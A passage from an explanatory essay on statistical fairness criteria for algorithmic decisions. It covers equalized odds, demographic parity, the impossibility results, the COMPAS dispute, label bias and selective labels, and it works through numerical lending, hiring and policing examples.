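The incentive is also useless if no amount of data would help. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical case in which most defaults follow from layoffs, one group has less secure jobs, and nobody can predict layoffs when the loan is made. Collecting more data would not equalize the error rates in that case. Data also costs money, and a lender under pressure to be very accurate might pass the cost on to borrowers or lend only in the safest cases. The study of 2003 credit scores doesn't show how lenders would react, because it calculated the best thresholds for a fixed score without observing how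 any lender responded.

### People with the same outcome, equally accountable

Heidari and colleagues connect the claim that people with the same outcome deserve the same treatment to political philosophy. John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, regardless of the circumstances of their birth. To apply this idea to predictions, Heidari and colleagues distinguish what a person actually gets from the prediction from what the person is due, given only the factors for which it is acceptable to hold them accountable. They define a person's advantage as what the person gets minus what they are due. Equality of opportunity then requires that, among people who are due the same, the advantage has the same distribution whatever their circumstances.

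Suppose that what people are due is simply their true outcome Y, and what they get is the prediction Ŷ. The advantage Ŷ − Y has these values:

| | Ŷ = 1 (accepted) | Ŷ = 0 (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 (repays) | 0 | −1 |
| Y = 0 (defaults) | +1 | 0 |

Repayers have an advantage of −1 if the lender refuses them and 0 otherwise, so their advantage has the same distribution in both groups exactly when the true positive rates are equal. Defaulters have an advantage of +1 if the lender accepts them and 0 otherwise, so the false positive rates must be equal too. Equality of opportunity in this sense is therefore equivalent to equalized odds.

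If everyone is instead due the same amount, set to 1, all applicants fall into a single comparison, and the advantage has the same distribution in both groups only if their acceptance rates are equal, which is demographic parity. Both cases use the same formula for equality of opportunity but differ on what people are due.

This reading of equalized odds requires a strong assumption that all people with the same true outcome are equally accountable for it. What a person is due must not depend on circumstances such as race or family background. A lottery for school places would violate this condition if the winners earned more as adults and so repaid loans more often. Heidari and colleagues leave it to public deliberation and experts in each field to decide which factors people are accountable for.

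In the lender's causal diagram, both thrift and income affected repayment, and employers paid group 1 less. An applicant from group 1 could therefore default because she earns less, while an equally thrifty applicant from group 0 repays. Equalized odds compares her with the defaulters in group 0, some of whom had good wages and spent them carelessly. It requires only that she be as likely as they are to get a loan by mistake. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes at best reflect the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. They would accept equalized odds as a measure of fairness only after someone has examined whether equal accountability holds in the case at hand.

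### The case for demographic parity under past injustice

Suppose that 70% of group 1 would have repaid if pay had been equal, the same share as in group 0. Then 30 of the 60 people in group 1 who defaulted would have repaid. About 9 of these 30 get a loan at the defaulters' acceptance rate of 30%, but 24 would have got one at the repayers' rate of 80%. Those 15 extra loans would raise group 1's total from 50 to 65, the same as group 0's. If the groups would have been equal in a just world, demographic parity gives each group the share of loans it would have had in that world.

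Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) work out this defence in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, the measurements of those abilities, and the decision. Differences between groups can enter at each step. They borrow an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women repay less often because they are more likely to be single parents. If the groups have equal potential and unjust circumstances made their abilities unequal, members of the worse-off group are not responsible for the difference and should not be disadvantaged by it. This suggests that the decision should restore equality between the groups.

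This reasoning needs a moral theory as well as facts, since theories disagree about which circumstances are unjust. For example, some philosophers hold that all inequalities for which people are not responsible are unjust, while others see nothing unjust in the advantage children get from parents who read them bedtime stories. *Relative notions of fairness* adds that the defence requires only that differences in ability and ambition cancel out between groups, not that all individuals be equally able.

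Demographic parity also has practical uses. Hertweck and colleagues trace its popularity in hiring to 1978 US guidelines, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of another's rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* mentions its use in research on the overrepresentation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system.

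But Hertweck and colleagues do not accept the defence as a general rule, and give a counterexample. In it, a severe disorder is more common among children of one group because discrimination has kept their mothers in polluted neighbourhoods. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The groups began with equal potential and the difference is unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. Yet any departure from the test's results would leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child migraines, without making anyone better off.

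In their other example, rescue drones save the most lives after a flood by flying to a crowded city and mostly ignoring the suburbs. One group lives in the city and the other in the suburbs, and people in the city are ten times as likely to be saved. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness favours equal chances of rescue here even if no injustice explains who lives where, although a good policy would balance this against the number of lives saved. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the medical one. If both examples are right, past injustice is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify demographic parity.

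Weerts and colleagues explain the difference between such cases by who benefits from a positive prediction. A qualified job applicant benefits from an interview regardless of how well she would later perform, so equal interview rates can make up for unequal schooling. But the benefit of a medical treatment depends on whether the patient has the disease, and the benefit of a loan depends on whether the borrower can repay it. Among the 30 people in group 1 who would have repaid in a just world, the extra loans go to those who will default in this one, and a debt they can't pay does not remedy the injustice they suffered.

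That reply is strongest for large loans and for borrowers whom default would ruin. It applies little to interviews, or to places on a training course that would help everyone who took it. It also doesn't automatically justify equalized odds. Weerts and colleagues think that equalized odds can be justified in lending after past injustice, because a group that has already suffered has reason to object to more than its share of wrongful refusals. But they point out that equal error rates don't always mean equal benefit. If a false positive and a false negative had the same value to the people concerned, a model whose only errors were false positives in one group and equally many false negatives in the other could treat both groups equally well while violating equalized odds.

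### Predictions come before outcomes

Conditioning on the outcome also delays any check of equalized odds. Loi and Heitz define Y as an outcome that is unknown when the decision is made. On the day of the application, a lender knows the applicant's features, group and score. It can check demographic parity that day by counting how many people it accepts from each group, but it can't calculate a true positive rate until it knows who repaid. In the credit-score study, it took 18 to 24 months to find out who had defaulted, and a lender makes many more decisions in that time.

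The lender can use older records to choose thresholds that would have equalized past error rates. These thresholds will work for new applicants only if the relationship between score, group and repayment stays the same. A recession that hits one group's employers harder could change it. The lender can also estimate future error rates from its current scores, but this assumes the scores are right, which is part of what the check is supposed to establish.

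Even when all the outcomes are known, equalized odds describes groups, not individuals. An applicant from group 1 might read that 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in her group get a loan. When she applies, neither she nor the lender knows for certain whether she will repay, so she can't tell which figure applies to her.

The true positive rate also need not equal an applicant's own chance of getting a loan, even if she is a repayer. Suppose the 8 repayers whom the lender refused in group 1 all live in one postcode, where the model refuses everybody. Repayers from that postcode had no chance of a loan, while the group's other repayers were certain to get one. The true positive rate is still 80%, and equalized odds still holds. Dwork and colleagues designed their similarity condition to rule out arbitrary distinctions of this kind between individuals, which cannot be detected by comparing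 group averages.

The averages also leave out people who never apply. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that a model that satisfies equalized odds could still satisfy it if half of one group's applicants stayed away, even if the lender had discouraged them from applying.

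## The objection from unequal base rates

A predictor can violate equalized odds simply because one group has a higher base rate than another, even if it works equally well for both. A hiring case that philosophers call Jobs 2 shows how. An employer gives every applicant a free aptitude test, which is highly but not perfectly accurate. Other employers discriminate against a minority, so many of its qualified members are still looking for work, and minority applicants are more often qualified than majority applicants. The results are these:

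| | Passed the test | Failed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, qualified | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Minority, not qualified | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Majority, qualified | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Majority, not qualified | 5 | 90 | 95 |

In both groups, 90% of the people who pass the test are qualified and 90% of the people who fail are unqualified, so the test satisfies predictive parity. It passes 95% of qualified minority applicants and 82% of qualified majority applicants. It passes 18% of unqualified minority applicants and 5% of unqualified majority applicants. Both rates differ between the groups by 13 percentage points, so the test violates equalized odds.

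The employer holds both groups to the same standard. In each group, 10 qualified and 90 unqualified people failed the test. Nine in ten of those who passed were qualified in both groups, but four times as many people from the minority passed. The test therefore misses 10 of the 190 qualified people in one group, about 5%, and 10 of the 55 in the other, about 18%.

The employer could equalize the rates with Hardt and colleagues' repair. If the test reports only a pass or a fail and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best repair gives both groups a true positive rate of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 16%. To reach those rates, the employer would have to reject 23 minority applicants who passed, 21 of them qualified, and accept 11 majority applicants who failed, 10 of them unqualified. Mistakes among the 450 applicants would rise from 45 to about 72, and the minority group,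 which other employers already mistreat, would lose places.

### Why the criteria conflict

The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains p × N truly positive people, so it has TPR × p × N true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N truly negative people gives

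FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the minority in Jobs 2, this is 190/110 × 1/9 × 0.947, or 18%, and for the majority it is 55/95 × 1/9 × 0.818, or 5%. The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it applies to human judges as well as computer programs.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the second and third factors are equal. The first factor is the odds of a positive outcome, which differ whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. With the base rates of Jobs 2, the minority's false positive rate would be three times the majority's. Chouldechova found this conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates.

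It disappears if the base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives perfect prediction as the only other exception, but the identity allows a little more. If a test never passes an unqualified person, its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Such a test could pass 60% of qualified applicants in each group and satisfy both equalized odds and equal PPV, despite missing the other 40%. It would still fail predictive parity for negative predictions, because more of the people who failed would be qualified in the group with the higher base rate. To pass on that count as well, a useful test would have to be perfect. (The identity also permits a predictor with no true positives at all, which nobody would want.)

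Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of truly positive people and y the average score of truly negative people. Equalized odds requires x to be the same in both groups, and y as well. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. Rearranging gives

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x),

which contains the same odds as before. Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, and then every score is a certain and correct prediction.

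Miconi (2017), in *The Impossibility of "Fairness"*, added the criterion that the ratio of predicted positives to actual positives be the same in each group. According to Hedden, Miconi showed that no two of equalized odds, predictive parity and this new criterion can hold together, with the same exceptions. In Jobs 2 the ratio is 200 to 190 in the minority and 50 to 55 in the majority, so the test fails Miconi's criterion too.

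Equal opportunity, which is weaker than equalized odds, is compatible with equal PPV because it lets the false positive rates differ to offset the difference in odds. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* cites a similar finding that scores can be calibrated while meeting a constraint on one error rate, but not on both. Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, identify the largest sets of common fairness criteria that a yes-or-no predictor can satisfy together.

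### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials consult its scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. The scores draw on 137 questions, none of them about race. In 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants.

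Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that a black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) explains that Northpointe started with the score and looked at what people did, while ProPublica started with what people did and looked at their scores.

Both were right about the facts. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) analyses records from Broward County. In those records, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending gives a false positive rate of 49% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The false negative rates are 29% and 49%, respectively. The PPVs differ by only 5 points.

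The difference in base rates, 51% for black defendants against 39% for white defendants in Chouldechova's data, explains much of the gap in error rates. If the PPVs and true positive rates had been equal, the identity would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe could have closed the gap in error rates only by giving up equal PPV, unless it made the predictions much more accurate. This doesn't settle which kind of equality courts should want. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates from the risk tools used before trial, but it never passed.

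### People far from the threshold

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, accept that people naturally read a gap in error rates as a sign of a badly designed algorithm, but they think this is often a mistake. One reason is infra-marginality. A threshold treats two groups alike if the marginal case, the least promising person it accepts, is equally promising in each group. Error rates, however, average over everyone with the same outcome, including people nowhere near the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread through the whole group as well as on where the threshold lies.

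Suppose another 110 minority applicants take the test in Jobs 2, all of them so clearly unqualified that they fail. The minority's false positive rate drops from 18% (20 in 110) to 9% (20 in 220). The standard and every earlier applicant's result stay the same, but an auditor who looked only at error rates would find that the gap between the groups had shrunk by more than two thirds.

Police decisions about whom to arrest affect courts' error rates in the same way. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court applying its usual standard of proof would acquit almost all of them. The same court would convict far more people, both rightly and wrongly, if the police arrested only those against whom they had strong evidence.

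Corbett-Davies and colleagues also object to the consequences of enforcing such criteria. They consider a college that wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead such a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have admitted. They propose that the college instead choose its aims openly and design its policy to serve them. For people who judge policies by their results, this is a strong argument against designing policies to satisfy equalized odds. It has less force for someone who thinks that a qualified applicant has a claim to equal treatment whatever the results for the class.

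### Coins in two rooms

Hedden argues that equalized odds is not a necessary condition of fairness at all, even when base rates are equal. Imagine that each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

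| Room | Label | People | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The true positive rate is 90% in room A and 60% in room B, and the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. Room B has more errors because its coins all have a probability of heads close to 0.5, which makes them hard to predict.

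Yet the algorithm seems perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the one feature that matters, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate equalized odds, fairness does not require equalized odds. Hedden adds that the argument doesn't depend on coins. One could take any calibrated predictor of loan default, assign the borrowers to rooms at random, and get unequal error rates between the rooms.

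Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is met in this case. Predictive parity is not met, because 75% of the predictions of heads come true in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden finds calibration plausible as a requirement because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups.

Surviving one example does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, and Hedden says it is probably not sufficient. A lender could give everyone in group 0 a score of 0.7 and everyone in group 1 a score of 0.4 because those are the groups' base rates. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would be judging applicants only by their group. The philosopher Lily Hu, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a further doubt that a score can mean the same thing for all the many groups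 a person belongs to, since only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every one. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that we don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Equal error rates without equal treatment

Equalized odds also seems insufficient for fairness. In a companion case called Graduate School 2, a university screens applicants with an accurate but imperfect program that it instructs to satisfy equalized odds. A disadvantaged minority values education highly, so its applicants are more often qualified. To keep the error rates equal, the program rejects some minority applicants because of their group, though they are likely to be qualified and it would have accepted them had they been in the majority. The repair of Jobs 2 described above does the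 same to 23 people.

A trial can go wrong in the same way. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence. Prosecutors charge white people only when the evidence is strong, but charge black people even when it is weak. Suppose all innocent white defendants face strong evidence, and the jury convicts 30% of them. Suppose also that half of innocent black defendants face strong evidence and are convicted 50% of the time, while the other half face weak evidence and are convicted 10% of the time, so that their overall conviction rate is also 30%. If the rates for guilty defendants balance out in a similar way, the trials satisfy equalized odds, even though any black defendant who faces strong evidence is worse off for being black.

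### Error rates as a warning

Hellman defends comparisons of error rates by separating what people should believe from what they should do. A doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies may still recommend treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In each example the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence. Predictive parity helps a judge know how far to believe a score, but not how to weigh a wrongful detention against a wrongful release.

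Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If this ratio differs greatly between two groups, that suggests somebody has weighed the two errors differently for each group. This seemed to have happened with COMPAS, whose errors more often overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. The contrast is greater in Jobs 2, where the false positive rate is about three and a half times the false negative rate in the minority, and the reverse is true in the majority.

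But Hellman accepts the point about infra-marginality. The ratio depends on who is in each group, so it can differ even if the decision maker weighs mistakes identically. Unequal ratios are therefore only a sign that something may be wrong, and Hellman identifies two problems to look for. The data may be inaccurate and biased against one group, as when police arrest black offenders more often than white offenders. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the decision then makes worse. If inferior schools led some people to leave education early, and leaving early predicts reoffending, a court that relies on this prediction adds to the harm those schools did.

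Hellman's reply does not establish equalized odds as a requirement, but it does answer the suggestion that an unavoidable gap in error rates can be ignored. Like Hellman, Hedden allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness. An investigation of the gap would distinguish Jobs 2 from COMPAS. In Jobs 2, it would find discrimination by other employers, but the test gives the victims a better chance of a job. With COMPAS, a false positive can keep someone in jail, and the group with more false positives has a history of unjust treatment. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, makes the related point that the same errors would look quite different if a high score brought a defendant helpful services instead of detention.

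However, equal ratios don't rule out a problem. In Graduate School 2 the error rates are equal, so Hellman's ratio is equal too, and comparing ratios would give nobody a reason to investigate.

Hellman prefers to make the algorithm more accurate, so that there are fewer errors to divide between the groups. This may mean letting the algorithm use race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people, and an algorithm given a person's race could account for the difference. Hellman argues that American law forbids this less often than many computer scientists assume.

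### Are people like coins?

The groups in Hedden's example have no history. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* explains that this matters because anyone in room A would have had the same coin, score and prediction in room B, so nobody can complain of being treated differently because of their room. The same is true in the philosopher Robert Long's example of a professor who marks two classes by the same standards when one happens to contain more excellent papers. It is usually not true of race or sex, which affect where people live, what they earn and how the police treat them. If someone had been of a different race, the features the algorithm used would probably have been different.

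In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Other critics argue that whether a prediction is fair depends partly on the circumstances of real groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others.

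Hedden acknowledges that rooms differ from races but replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. That is correct, but equalized odds might still be necessary for groups whose membership shapes people's lives, and the rooms are not such groups. Jobs 2 also tests this narrower claim, because its groups are social and one of them suffers discrimination. The difference between people and coins does not show that the employer's test in that case is unfair.

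### Comparing people who are alike

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proposes to change the comparison instead of giving up the criterion. Researchers who study the effects of a treatment often use matching, in which they pair each treated person with a similar untreated one. Beigang applies this to fairness by comparing only members of the two groups who are alike in the relevant features, and argues that matched versions of equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict. Matching can remove the difference in base rates that produces the conflict, provided that people who are alike in those features are also equally likely to have a positive outcome. (Beigang separately proves that counterfactual fairness conflicts with the ordinary versions of both criteria under certain conditions.)

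In Jobs 2, the majority has 50 people who passed the test and 100 who failed. If the test result is the relevant feature, the employer randomly picks 50 people who passed and 100 who failed from the minority. On average, 45 of those who passed and 10 of those who failed are qualified. The majority has the same figures, so the two groups' error rates no longer differ.

If we again match applicants by test result, but after the repair that turned away 23 minority applicants, the true positive rate is about 72% for the minority and 84% for the majority. The original test therefore satisfies the matched criterion and the repair violates it, while the opposite is true for ordinary equalized odds. The matched criterion also gives the intuitive answer in Graduate School 2, because some rejected minority applicants resemble majority applicants whom the program accepts. It gives no answer about Hedden's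 rooms, because nobody in room A has a coin with the same label as anybody in room B.

Honenberger and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS by pairing black and white defendants of the same sex and age, with the same number of earlier convictions and the same charge. Matching them this way reduced the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates from 42 percentage points to 14, and the gap in PPV from 5 points to under 3. Other ways of matching left larger gaps, and the false positive rate remained higher for black defendants in every version.

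The remaining gap could mean that COMPAS treats similar people differently, or that the pairs differed in ways the researchers did not match on. They matched on only four features, while the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. Matching also changed the sample. Some records appeared up to seven times, and only 20% of the matched defendants had more than one earlier conviction, compared with 51% in the full data.

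Someone also has to decide which features are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Beigang's proposal assumes race can be separated from the traits that go with it, and that scholars who regard race as socially constructed deny this. Even if race can be separated from those traits, the choice of features can hide an injustice. In the lender's causal diagram, employers pay group 1 less. Matching on income would compare a refused applicant from group 1 only with low earners from group 0, so the comparison would leave out the pay gap that helped cause her refusal.

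## When the outcome is misrecorded, missing or changed by the decision

In the trial, the lender made loans to all 200 applicants and correctly recorded who repaid, so the calculations so far could take the outcome as given. Lenders, courts and employers rarely have data like that. An outcome may be recorded incorrectly, an earlier decision may have prevented it from being recorded, or the record may be correct but the decision itself may have changed the outcome. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, so any of these problems can make a fair predictor look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

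### Arrests that stand for crimes

Kusner and colleagues describe a city that wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. The city combines a register of residents' race and neighbourhood with police records, and sets Y = 1 for everyone with a record of arrest. Racial groups live in different neighbourhoods because housing is segregated, and the police make more arrests where they have more officers. Y = 0 therefore means only that the police have not caught someone. Machine learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and they call this kind of systematic error label bias.

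Suppose each group has 1,000 residents, of whom 200 have committed a crime. The police have arrested 40 of these 200 in group 0 and 120 in group 1, whose neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, and they have arrested nobody who is innocent. Here are the error rates of two predictors, one that flags exactly the people with an arrest record and one that flags exactly the people who committed a crime:

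| Predictor | Outcome used for the check | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags arrests | Arrests | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Flags arrests | Crimes | 20% and 60% | 0% and 0% |
| Flags crimes | Arrests | 100% and 100% | 17% and 9% |
| Flags crimes | Crimes | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |

The predictor of arrests satisfies equalized odds according to the arrest records, but it flags three times as many offenders in group 1 as in group 0. The predictor of crimes makes no mistakes, but an auditor who had only the arrest records would count the 160 uncaught offenders in group 0 as false positives and conclude that it violates equalized odds. Fixing that supposed violation would make the predictor worse. If the city sends more officers wherever the predictor of arrests flags more people, they will make more arrests there, and next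 year's records will be even more lopsided.

Kusner and colleagues conclude that enforcing equal opportunity does not remedy this kind of unfairness. An auditor also cannot detect it from the arrest records, because the records would look the same if the police caught offenders equally often in both groups and group 1 had committed three times as many crimes. To tell the two situations apart, the city would need other evidence, such as a survey of crime victims. Kusner and colleagues would model the differences in enforcement and base predictions on that model, which requires causal assumptions.

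Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured label bias in health care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for future illness. But the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients have less access to care. At the score above which patients qualified automatically, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

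Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the scores passed a calibration check against the recorded outcome. The researchers could detect the bias only because they also had records of illness. Checking equalized odds against costs would not have revealed this bias either.

### Repayment that nobody sees

A lender ordinarily learns whether someone will repay a loan only by giving them one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises with bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that defendant would have done if released.

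Suppose the lender in the trial had refused everyone with a negative prediction, 35 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1. It would still know that 56 of the people it accepted from group 0 repaid and 9 defaulted. But the true positive rate also depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If that number is m, the rates for group 0 are

- true positive rate = 56 / (56 + m)
- false positive rate = 9 / (9 + 35 − m).

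The lender knows only that m is somewhere between 0 and 35. The possibilities for both groups are these:

| | If no refused applicant would have repaid | If every refused applicant would have repaid | In the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, true positive rate | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| Group 0, false positive rate | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| Group 1, true positive rate | 100% | 39% | 80% |
| Group 1, false positive rate | 26% | 100% | 30% |

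The lender's own records are thus compatible with equalized odds and with very large violations of it in either direction.

Leaving out the refused applicants makes the true positive rate 100% in every group, because everyone who remains got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero. A lender could therefore refuse almost every good borrower in one group and still show no gap.

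The figures are less trivial if the lender tests a new model on people an older process accepted, because the new model would refuse some of them. But they still describe only applicants the older process accepted. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

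### What assumptions can add

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes two ways to proceed. The cautious one assumes nothing about the missing outcomes and works out the full range of conclusions that the data allow. This is harder than calculating each quantity's range separately, because the same missing outcomes affect several quantities. In the table above, for instance, group 0 can't have both a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 20%.

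Even without assumptions, the data can sometimes show that an algorithm could be improved. This can matter in American employment law, which forbids a hiring practice with a disparate impact, even one that serves a business need, if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need too. Liu, Molinari and Velez give a test for whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available compromises between fairness and accuracy. If the algorithm fails, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their result applies to demographic parity, which can be measured without outcomes, but not to equalized odds.

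The other way is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid equally often. The lender can then estimate the missing repayment rates from accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, and calculate any error rate.

The assumption fails if a loan officer also relies on something outside the files, such as an impression from an interview. If those impressions help predict repayment, accepted applicants will repay more often than refused applicants with identical files would have. An automatic rule that uses only recorded features avoids this problem but can create another. If it refuses everyone who scores below 0.5, no accepted applicants resemble the refused ones. The estimate therefore also needs overlap, which means that applicants of every kind have some chance of acceptance. Valdrighi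 and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a decision maker has to make some decisions at random to avoid making bias worse. A lender could do this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, accepting some extra defaults in exchange for the information.

Many lenders would instead let a model fill in the gaps, and this can hide a violation. Suppose 32 of the 50 people whom the lender refused in group 1 would have repaid. The group's true positive rate is then 32 out of 64, or 50%. If the model guesses that only 8 of them would have repaid, the lender calculates 32 out of 40, or 80%, the same as in group 0. Valdrighi and colleagues express this error as

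measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / s),

where r is the share of the group that the lender refused, e is how much the model overestimates repayment among the people it refused, and s is the share of the whole group that counts as repaying once the gaps are filled. Here r = 0.5, e = −0.48 and s = 0.4, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

A lender that adjusts its decisions until the measured gap disappears may therefore exploit the model's errors without treating anyone more fairly. Valdrighi and colleagues guard against this by estimating how wrong the model is about refused applicants, giving extra weight to its errors on accepted applicants who resemble them. Their method also assumes that decisions depend only on the recorded features and group, so an officer's unrecorded impressions would undermine it.

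### With and without the intervention

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead, because many predictions are made to help someone change the outcome. For example, a school might predict which students will fail an exam so that it can offer them tutoring. If a student predicted to fail gets a tutor and passes, the prediction looks like a false positive, even though the student might have failed without the tutor.

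Statisticians describe such cases using two potential outcomes for each person, Y⁰ without the intervention and Y¹ with it. Let D = 1 if the person gets the intervention and D = 0 otherwise. The recorded outcome is Y¹ if D = 1 and Y⁰ if D = 0, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use this notation to distinguish two versions of equalized odds:

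- Observational equalized odds holds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. This is Hardt and colleagues' criterion, applied to the outcome on record.
- Counterfactual equalized odds holds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y⁰.

In their work, Y = 1 is a bad outcome, such as failing an exam, and a positive prediction flags someone as at risk. They use Y⁰ because people deciding whom to help usually want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The choice depends on the decision. A lender, for example, would use Y¹ because it wants to know whether applicants would repay if they got a loan.

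Suppose that each of two groups has 100 people, of whom 50 would suffer some harm without help and 50 would not. A predictor flags 80% of the people at risk and 20% of the others in both groups, so counterfactual equalized odds holds. Help always works. It reaches 10 of the 50 people at risk in group 0 and 30 of the 50 in group 1, and whether someone gets it has nothing to do with the flag. The records will look like this:

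| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and got help | 10 people, 8 flagged | 30 people, 24 flagged |
| Suffered harm (Y = 1) | 40 people, 32 flagged | 20 people, 16 flagged |
| Suffered no harm (Y = 0) | 60 people, 18 flagged | 80 people, 34 flagged |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Measured false positive rate | 30% | 42.5% |

Of the 18 flagged people in group 0 who came to no harm, 10 were never at risk and help protected the other 8. Of the 34 such people in group 1, 10 were never at risk and help protected the other 24. The predictor seems to raise more false alarms about group 1 only because that group got more help.

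An agency that trusted these rates might apply Hardt and colleagues' repair. If it regards a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, the best common point is group 1's pair of measured rates. To reach it, the agency keeps 95% of the flags in group 0 and flags 20% of the people there who had no flag. Group 0's measured rates are then 80% and 42.5%, as in group 1. But among people who would have come to no harm without help, the share with a flag rises from 20% to 35% in group 0 and stays at 20% in group 1, so the repair closes an apparent gap of 12.5 points but creates a real one of 15.

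### How often the two versions diverge

Coston and colleagues prove that a predictor that satisfies the observational version also satisfies the counterfactual one only if certain differences between the groups cancel out exactly. These include differences in how often people at risk get help and in how they fare with it. The differences vanish if, among other things, both groups have the same base rates with and without help and the same chance of getting help at each level of risk. They think this is unlikely where one group is more likely to get an intervention, which research suggests happens in child welfare investigations and criminal justice.

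They also simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risks. An intervention that cut the chance of harm by 90% reached 71% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. They then equalized the groups' measured error rates, using a version of the repair that works with average scores instead of yes-or-no predictions:

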